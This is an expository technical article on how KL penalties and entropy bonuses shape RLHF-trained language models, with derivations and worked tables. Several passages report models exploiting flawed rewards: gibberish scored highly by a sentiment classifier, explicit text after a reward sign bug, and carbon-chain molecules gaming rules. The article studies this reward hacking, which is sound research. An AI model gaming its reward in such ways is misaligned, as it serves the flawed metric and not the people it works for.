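# How KL and entropy regularization shape a language model trained against a reward model

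## What is optimized when a language model is trained against a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will choose. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model. Developers use RLHF to turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions or writes in a desired style.

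Training rarely maximizes the reward model's score alone. Most versions of the method subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, and some add a bonus for keeping the outputs random. These terms are called regularization. Their weight affects how varied the finished model's responses are, how much they reflect minority preferences, and how much damage an error in the reward model can do.

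### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write it:

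π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which is why nearly every formula in this field contains log-probabilities.

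Training changes token probabilities, but the reward model scores complete responses, so it is easiest to think of the policy as one distribution over all the complete responses to a prompt. Small changes to each token's probability can greatly change the probability of a response. If each token of a 100-token response has probability 0.90, the response has a probability of about 0.00003. Raising each token's probability to 0.95 makes the response about 220 times as likely.

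### From demonstrations to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a three-stage pipeline. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, gives the loss as the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the demonstrated tokens. The policy starts as a copy of the resulting model, and a second, frozen copy becomes the reference model, π_ref.

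In the second stage, people compare responses sampled from the model instead of scoring them, because scores proved unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that labelers used the scale differently and that their scores drifted as the model changed. Comparisons are noisy too. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four continuations, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Hired labelers agreed with one another 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% on summaries. Because labelers are rarely unanimous, a reward model fitted to such data has to represent degrees of preference.

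The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, does this with a single score per item. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from a positive "strength" for each item and writes the strength as e^r, where r can be any number. A response then wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths:

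P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Rearranging gives ln[P / (1 − P)] = r₁ − r₂, so the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that people prefer the first response. A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means the first response wins 73% of comparisons, and a difference of 2 means it wins 88%. The same 73% could come from one judge who picks the first response 73% of the time or from a population in which 73% of people firmly prefer it.

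To build the reward model, developers take the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and response y. Training minimizes −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the data, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four options and used a version of the loss for several options, which reduces to this one when there are two.

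The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Each prompt can have its own arbitrary constant, so a score of 3 on one prompt can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 1 on another. These constants do no harm when the language model is trained against the reward model, because they shift the score of every possible policy equally. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, shifts the scores so that human-written reference summaries average zero.

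The scale of the rewards does affect the policy, because halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the weight of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1, after which a difference of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% preference.

Even the differences between scores are reliable only if the comparisons are adequate. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that, for a fixed list of items, the data determine the scores up to a constant only if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. A response that has never lost breaks this condition, and its best-fitting score is infinite. Language data are far sparser than the condition requires, since most responses appear in one comparison or none, so the reward model has to generalize from similar text. The Bradley–Terry model must also describe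 people's choices correctly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews statistical work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when choices follow this model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

### What happens with the reward alone

The third stage is reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely while limiting how much each update changes the policy. The simplest objective is the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over prompts x and the policy's responses y.

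For a single prompt, the expected reward is the average of the rewards of all possible responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average cannot exceed the largest reward, and equals it only when all the probability is on responses with that reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) therefore conclude in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or divides it among several if they tie exactly.

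Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer A 73% of the time, so that A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The expected reward is the probability that the policy answers A, so the best policy always answers A. If the difference in reward were only 0.01, which corresponds to people preferring A 50.25% of the time, the best policy would still always answer A. Maximizing expected reward therefore discards the reward model's information about how strong the preference is.

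Korbak and colleagues stress that the optimum stays the same even if training explores every sequence uniformly and the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also consider the objection that translation or summarization may require only one good output. They reply that a full distribution is still useful because it carries information about the model's uncertainty, and because the single most probable output is often poor, while methods that draw on the whole distribution do better. These are good reasons to keep the distribution, but they justify variety as a means to those benefits and don't establish how much of it a given task needs.

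Experiments show the collapse, usually together with a second failure. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model, without a penalty, to maximize an artificial reward, which was a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be a positive review. Given the start of a sentence about a woman in love, the model twice produced the same string of disconnected words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". Producing the same text twice is the predicted collapse. The gibberish is the second failure, because the classifier scored it highly even though nobody would call it a happy continuation.

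*SuperHF* (2023) reports a cleaner measurement for a related method that replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training. Without a penalty, the completions earned the highest rewards but became very similar. A substantial penalty preserved nearly all the diversity and lowered the reward only slightly. The paper classes the loss of diversity as reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. If Korbak and colleagues are right, that label is too narrow, because a flawless reward would also reduce diversity.

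### Entropy, KL divergence and the objective

Entropy, one of the two quantities needed to state the penalty, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −ln π(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when one response has all the probability and highest when all responses are equally likely.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions. For the policy and the reference model it is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, again over the policy's responses:

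KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π of ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

If the reference model gives the two responses A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, since averaging over the reference model's responses instead gives KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is 0.31 nats here. The usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), also called reverse KL.

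The regularized objective is then

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), averaged over prompts,

where β, the KL coefficient, sets how much reward a given departure from the reference model must earn. The table works this out for four policies and two values of β, with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B as before.

| Probability of A | Entropy (nats) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
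|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (reference) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Of the four policies, the best at β = 1 answers A 80% of the time, and the best at β = 0.1 never answers B. A small β can therefore allow near-collapse, which the penalty is meant to discourage. For any β above zero, the objective has exactly one maximizer, given by a short formula.

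There are too many possible responses to compute the average over all of them, so the training algorithm samples a response and uses ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x) as an estimate. A single estimate can be negative. If the policy assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and B is sampled, the estimate is ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, which acts as a bonus for a response that has become rarer. The average over many samples is still positive. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual implementation, in which the last token receives the reward and every token receives a penalty of β times its own log-ratio. The token penalties sum to the penalty for the whole response, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

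Tomasz Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), separates the log-ratio into two parts. One rewards text that is likely under the reference model. The other rewards text that is unlikely under the policy itself, and on average it equals an entropy bonus. The thesis notes that the combined reward therefore changes with the policy, whereas the reward in a standard reinforcement learning problem stays fixed.

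### Two reasons for the penalty

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for the KL term. The term encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy from producing text too unlike the reward model's training data. The InstructGPT paper mentions only the second purpose, which it describes as limiting overoptimization, while Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the first.

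Either reason can apply without the other. With a perfect reward model, errors on unfamiliar text would no longer be a concern, but a maximizer would still settle on one response. That matters much less when a user needs one correct answer and doesn't care about variety, though the reward model's errors matter as much as before. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new human judgments throughout training, so that the reward model kept learning from the policy's current outputs. This helped with summaries but not with the simpler style tasks. Such data improve the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar text, but they don't stop a maximizer from settling on one response.

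Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant to the prompt, because their labelers judged only style. At one point, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. Overnight, the model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because the labelers had instructions to rate such text very low. Staying close to the reference model kept the text from becoming gibberish but did not protect against a reward that favored the wrong outputs.

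### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than large language models. In KL control, a branch of control theory from the 2000s, an agent maximizes a reward while staying close to a prior way of acting. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this to networks that generate sequences. They trained a small network on 30,000 melodies, then fine-tuned it on hand-written rules of music theory with a penalty for KL divergence from the original network. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the penalty by β, which gives the same trade-off.

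In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes fell in excessively repeated stretches, and fine-tuning cut that almost to zero. For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained a network on the rules alone. Its melodies had an average log-probability of −3.65 per note under the original network, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. They already justified the penalty partly by the need for variety and partly by their distrust of the reward. In a second experiment, on drug-like molecules, they had to add rules after noticing that a model could score well by writing long chains of carbon atoms.

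Ziegler and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human choices. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Before training, they lowered its temperature, which concentrated probability on the more likely tokens. They used this sharpened model as the reference, so the penalty kept the policy close to a distribution already less varied than the pretrained model's. People preferred continuations from a model fine-tuned with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time. The summarization and InstructGPT papers used the same penalty with larger models, and Lambert describes KL divergence from a reference model as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026.

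## What distribution does the objective ask for?

For a prompt x, one policy maximizes the regularized objective exactly. It gives each response the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where exp(z) means e^z. This is the target distribution. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides by a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

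Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The partition function Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. It depends on the prompt but not on any particular response.

The two responses in the earlier example, A and B, have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 1 and 0. The formula gives A a probability of 80.3% at β = 1 and 99.997% at β = 0.1. B keeps some probability at any β above zero, but a small β makes it so rare that a user would almost never see it.

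### Deriving the formula

The probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier is the standard tool for maximizing under such a constraint. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, sets out the steps. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over y of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. Add λ × (sum of the π(y) − 1), and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

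r(y) − β [ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + (λ/β − 1). The term in parentheses is the same for every response, so π(y) equals π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) times a constant. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the constant is 1/Z.

The same equation shows that every response has the same net reward under π*, where net reward means the reward after the penalty, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This shared value is β ln Z. If one response had a higher net reward than another, shifting a little probability from the other to it would raise the objective.

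A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that π* is the maximum. A second derivation does, and it needs no calculus. Rearranging the target formula gives r(y) = β ln Z + β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference model cancels out:

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. Since KL divergence is positive unless the two distributions are identical, π* is the only maximizer and the best possible value is β ln Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this result and several others from that property of KL divergence. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof and states its one condition, that Z must be finite. Z is always finite if the reward has an upper limit or the number of possible responses is finite, as Dymetman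 points out, so a cap on response length is enough.

Two KL divergences now appear in the argument. The penalty contains the divergence from the reference model, while the rewritten objective contains the divergence from the target, π*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states that any policy π falls short of the target's objective value by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). This holds even when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces π*. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the identity in such a case. It adjusts a model's internal activations without changing its weights, and the best policy these adjustments can produce is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

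The formula is much older than RLHF. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with β as the temperature. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) derived the same form for a reinforcement learning agent with a KL penalty toward a baseline policy. Dymetman traces it through KL control and judges that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently. In several recent papers, including *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), β is the reciprocal of the coefficient used here, so a large β there means a weak penalty.

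### A rare response with a high reward

Dividing the target probability of one response by that of another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

The target odds of one response over another are the reference odds multiplied by e (about 2.72) for every β of extra reward. The ratio is easy to compute because the sum over all responses cancels, and methods that train directly on preference pairs rely on this.

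The reward enters only as r/β, so rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β. A reported β of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. An arbitrary constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 4. The least likely response has the highest reward. The table shows the target at several values of β.

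| β | Response 1 (reward 0) | Response 2 (reward 1) | Response 3 (reward 2) | Response 4 (reward 4) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (reference) | 60.0% | 25.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 50.9% | 27.2% | 19.6% | 2.3% | 0.76 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 21.0% | 23.8% | 36.2% | 19.1% | 1.72 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 4.6% | 19.2% | 74.7% | 3.42 | 3.15 | 0.74 |
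| 0.25 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 3.99 | 4.56 | 0.03 |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

The ratio rule explains why the probability of response 4 rises so abruptly. The reference model makes response 1 sixty times as likely as response 4, so response 4 needs a reward advantage of β × ln 60, or about 4.1β, to become equally likely. Its actual advantage is 4. At β = 1 this is slightly too small, and response 4 has a probability of 19.1%, compared with 21.0% for response 1. At β = 0.25 the required advantage is only about 1, and response 4 is roughly 148,000 times as likely as response 1.

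The formula gives the same distribution whether or not the score of 4 is correct. If the reward model has overrated response 4, that mistaken preference is limited to 2.3% of outputs at a β of 4, but affects nearly every output at a β of 0.25.

As β falls from infinity to 1, entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.35, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four responses. The reward favors responses that the reference model neglected, so giving it moderate weight evens out the probabilities. Entropy collapses only at smaller β. If the reward had instead favored response 1, entropy would have fallen from the start. The KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model, which can mean more or less entropy depending on whether the reward favors responses that the reference model already makes likely.

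As β grows without limit, r/β shrinks to zero for every response and the target approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, the target puts all its probability on the highest-reward response among those the reference model can produce, a restriction that *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes. If several of these responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the target at every β, however high its reward.

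### How much reward a given divergence buys

Lowering β raises the expected reward, and the rate has an exact expression. When 1/β increases slightly, the probability of each response changes at the rate π*(y) × (r(y) − the expected reward under π*). Responses that score above the current average gain probability, and those below lose it. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

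rate of change of expected reward with 1/β = variance of the reward under π*

Dymetman derives the first half of this result another way, showing that the derivative of ln Z with respect to 1/β is the expected reward. Differentiating again gives the reward's variance.

A variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the target's expected reward. It has no effect when every response has the same score. In the example, the variance is 0.65 under the reference model, 1.76 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 0.25. Removing the penalty completely after β = 0.25 would add only 0.01 to the expected reward. The variance also differs between prompts, so a single β moves the policy a long way on prompts where the reference model's responses get very different scores, and hardly at all on prompts where they all score alike.

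The divergence from the reference model grows too, at 1/β times the same variance. Dividing the reward's growth rate by the divergence's shows that, at the target, each further nat of divergence adds β to the expected reward. At β = 0.5, for example, the target policy is at the point where another nat of divergence would add only half a unit of expected reward.

π* has the highest expected reward of any policy that diverges no further from the reference model. A policy with a higher expected reward and no greater divergence would have a higher value of the objective, which π* maximizes. Plotting the expected reward of π* against its KL divergence as β varies therefore traces a frontier, and every other policy lies on or below it.

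A developer could also cap the KL divergence from the reference model instead of penalizing it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the policy with the highest expected reward under a cap of Δ is unique and has the same exponential form, with β chosen so that the divergence equals Δ. When there are many prompts, a single β lets the divergence vary from prompt to prompt, whereas the same cap on every prompt implies a different β for each.

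Yang and colleagues also show that any policy near the frontier must be close to the target, π*. If a policy's divergence is within the cap and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible, then its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/β. For example, a policy that falls 0.05 short in reward is within 0.05 nats of π* at β = 1, and within 0.2 nats at β = 0.25.

Best-of-N sampling involves no training. It draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Earlier experiments found it competitive with reinforcement learning, and the theorem suggests a reason. In a simplified setting, best-of-N with N = e^Δ approaches the target with divergence Δ as responses get longer. This setting assumes that the reference model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which is true of real text. *The Asymptotics of Language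 Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) works out the target for a reference model in which each token depends on the one before, which is still much simpler than a modern language model.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the frontier for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference model, which roughly means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². No policy can then raise the expected reward above the reference model's by more than √(2σ² × KL). A policy at this bound therefore needs at least four times the KL divergence to double its gain. When the reward is exactly normal under the reference model, the target reaches the bound at every β.

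### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. The formula for π* has the same form, so Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence that the reward provides, and π* as the posterior. Dividing the objective by β gives ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*), which is a lower bound on ln Z, the log-probability of the evidence. Maximizing the objective is therefore a form of variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior by raising such a bound.

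The clearest example is a filter for offensive text. Suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive. The Bayesian reading is literal here because the likelihood is the probability of a definable event.

A reward model's scores can be positive, which would give likelihoods above 1. Subtracting the highest reward from every score prevents this without changing the target distribution. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) does the same in robotics. In the four-response example at β = 1, the likelihoods become 0.018, 0.050, 0.135 and 1. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep each one with probability equal to its likelihood, the kept responses follow π* exactly.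 About one draw in 19 is kept.

The construction is part of a wider framework called control as inference, which Levine (2018) explains in the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The framework gives each time step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. If we assume that every step was optimal and infer which actions were taken, we get the optimal policy of a regularized objective. Levine uses a uniform prior over actions, which reduces the KL penalty to an entropy bonus. He grants that the exponential may look at first like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it because it leads to a natural posterior.

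Levine also notes that the inference goes wrong when an environment's outcomes are random. Assuming success then amounts to assuming good luck, so the inferred policy takes excessive risks. Writing a single response avoids this problem because appending a token to a text has only one possible result.

The Bayesian reading matters to some safety researchers because a posterior is easier to reason about than the product of an optimizer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of text and explores ways to get useful predictions by specifying what the model should assume. These include prompting and fine-tuning with a KL penalty, though Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether "predictor" is the best description of a model after RLHF.

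### Is the likelihood really a likelihood?

The inoffensive-text example assumes a reward that is a log-probability and a β of 1, both of which are rare in RLHF. A smaller β gives one verdict from one classifier the weight of several independent verdicts. At β = 0.5, the likelihood is the square of the probability that the text is inoffensive, as if two independent judges had both approved it. At β = 0.1, it is the tenth power, as if ten had.

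A further problem with rewards from a Bradley–Terry model is that exp(r) at β = 1, after the highest reward is subtracted, equals the odds that people prefer a response to the top-scoring one, not the probability. The probability could be used instead as a genuine likelihood. For the four responses, this gives response 4 a posterior probability of 11.3%, compared with 19.1% under the standard formula. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule to the same prior and reward model, but they differ in what they treat as observed, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

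*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes "control as inference" as computation rather than statistical inference. It adds that a plain weighting factor can replace the optimality variable, so exp(r/β) need not be interpreted as a probability.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) raise a stronger objection in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*. They argue that exponentiating the reward ignores uncertainty about what the reward is. In their example, an agent can walk along a chain of states toward a final reward that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, losing a tiny amount of reward at each step, or leave the chain at any point. The walk is worth about nothing on average, so the exponential rule gives walking and leaving equal probability at every state. The expected number of attempts needed to reach the end then grows exponentially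 with the length of the chain. An agent that reasons correctly about which plans could be optimal reaches the end in one or two attempts.

Their criticism concerns agents that must explore to learn the reward, whereas RLHF usually trains against a fixed reward model. But the RLHF objective also ignores uncertainty about the reward. A reward model may score one response at 4 after training on many similar comparisons, and another at 4 by extrapolating far beyond its data. The factor exp(r/β) is the same for both.

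### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates modeling, which is choosing the target distribution, from inference, which is producing samples from that distribution or one close to it. A poor result can then come from a target that doesn't match what people want or from a failure to reach a good target, and these problems need different fixes.

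Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define the target distribution. If a dialogue system must never curse, the target can be the reference distribution with every response that contains a curse word removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up by the same factor so that they sum to one. This target needs neither a reward scale nor a β.

On the inference side, the difficulty is that the target covers complete responses while a language model picks one token at a time. For any partial response s, let V(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might finish it. The target's probability for the next token is then

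π_ref(token | s) × exp(V(s followed by the token) − V(s))

The target raises a token's probability when that token leads to good endings, even hundreds of tokens later. Computing V exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. The accept-or-discard procedure avoids that sum, but it is too slow to be practical when good responses are rare. PPO and similar methods instead train a network toward the target without computing V exactly.

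*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested the separation by pursuing the same target without training the language model. The method is intended for models that outsiders can use but not modify. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel and estimates V with a small additional network. It periodically resamples the attempts, tending to drop those with low estimates and duplicate those with high ones. With enough attempts and an accurate V, the results converge on π*. The tasks were online shopping, science experiments and crafting in a Minecraft-style game, and the rewards came from the environment, not a learned model. The method beat prompting, and with more computation it also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

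These results show that the formula is useful for sampling, but they are weaker evidence that the samples followed the target distribution. To save computation, Hwang and colleagues trained the additional network to predict ordinary future reward instead of V. They also note that one may want to keep only the best attempt, which discards the spread that distinguishes π* from plain maximization.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

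Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Their case, which they call a double dissociation, is that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL penalty, while minimizing a divergence from a target distribution works well without reinforcement learning. For the second claim they cite Generative Distributional Control, a method that reverses the order of the distributions in the divergence and obtains comparable results. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes a reward. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, formally describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

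The claim about generality is sound, but the claim about what causes the success is harder to accept, because the reward defines the target. With a constant reward, the target is the reference model, and matching it perfectly improves nothing. For the standard objective, the regularized reward and the negative divergence from π*, multiplied by β, differ only by a constant. They therefore have the same maximizer and the same gradient, so no experiment on that objective could show which of the two descriptions is correct.

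Distribution matching preserves diversity only if the target distribution is diverse, which depends on β, the reward and the reference model. Korbak and colleagues use distribution matching to explain how the penalized objective keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. But in the four-response example at β = 0.25, a policy that matches its target perfectly produces the same response 99.5% of the time.

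The authors concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training), such as β. They also say it does not yet explain a pattern in the 2022 RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, where expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The ceiling of √(2σ² × KL) has the same shape, and a policy would follow it exactly if rewards were normally distributed and every stage of training lay on the frontier. The second condition is doubtful because the theory describes where training at a given β should end, not the path it takes to get there.

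## How does an entropy bonus differ from a KL penalty?

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability, without comparing it to any other model. The objective becomes

J(π) = expected reward + α × H(π), averaged over prompts,

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy's distribution over responses and α is the weight of the bonus. This is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which is older than large language models. Taricco, in a review of entropy regularization, shows that its purpose varies with the setting. In ordinary online training the bonus encourages exploration. In learning from demonstrations, maximizing entropy settles which of many behaviors to infer when all of them would explain the expert's actions.

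### A pull toward uniform randomness

Suppose a prompt has M possible responses. The uniform distribution gives each a probability of 1/M, and the policy's KL divergence from it is

KL(π ‖ uniform) = average over y from π of ln[π(y | x) / (1/M)] = ln M − H(π)

Since ln M is a constant, adding α × H(π) has the same effect as subtracting α × KL(π ‖ uniform). An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference model considers every response equally likely. Putting a uniform reference into the target formula gives

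π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / α) / (sum of exp(r / α) over all responses)

The formula no longer includes the supervised fine-tuned model. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the target at α = 1 gives A a probability of 73%, which is also the share of comparisons that A wins. The KL penalty at β = 1 gave 80% because the supervised fine-tuned model already favored A.

### Why the uniform distribution is dangerous for text

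A robot choosing among a few movements can safely start from uniform randomness, but a language model can't. The model Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, which allows about 10^518 different strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense. Suppose, generously, that ten tokens would make sense at every position, so that 10^100 strings are sensible. If all sensible strings have one reward and all nonsense strings a lower one, the two groups get equal total probability when the rewards differ by

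α × ln(10^518 / 10^100) ≈ 963α

At α = 0.1, the reward gap would have to be 96 points, but a 2-point gap already corresponds to an 88% preference. The required gap doubles for 200-token strings.

Lowering α to 0.01 cuts the required gap to 9.6 points. But a sensible response that scores 1 point above another then becomes e^100 times as likely. In this example, weakening the bonus enough to exclude nonsense also removes nearly all variety among sensible responses with different scores.

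Under a KL penalty, the effect of nonsense strings depends on their total probability under the reference model, not on how many there are. If the reference model writes nonsense 1% of the time and nonsense scores no better than sensible text, the target contains at most 1% nonsense at any length. An entropy bonus is even riskier with a learned reward model, which may not give random tokens low scores.

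### The target with both terms

A developer can use both terms at once and maximize expected reward + α × H(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL penalty, as Korbak's thesis notes, combines an entropy bonus with a reward for text that is likely under the reference model:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − average over y from π of ln π_ref(y | x)

The last term, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy. Substituting this into the objective and collecting the entropy terms gives

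J(π) = average over y from π of [r(x, y) + β ln π_ref(y | x)] + (α + β) × H(π)

This is an entropy bonus of weight α + β with a modified reward, so the earlier formula applies:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(x, y) / (α + β))

The exponent on the reference model lies between 0 and 1. Raising the model's probabilities to a power below 1 and rescaling them flattens the distribution. For example, an exponent of 0.5 turns a 100 to 1 ratio between two probabilities into 10 to 1. The exponent is 1 when there is no entropy bonus, which gives the standard target, and 0 when there is no KL penalty, which removes the reference model from the target.

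The table applies the formula to the four responses from the previous section, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4.

| β | α | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5% | 4.6% | 19.2% | 74.7% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% | 13.1% | 26.7% | 52.7% | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 21.0% | 23.8% | 36.2% | 19.1% | 1.35 |
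| 0 | 1 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 11.2% | 83.1% | 0.60 |

Adding an entropy bonus without changing β never lowers the target's entropy. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of equal weight can lower it, as the last two rows show. The KL penalty had limited the probability of response 4, which is unlikely under the reference model. Without the penalty, response 4 gets most of the probability because of its reward.

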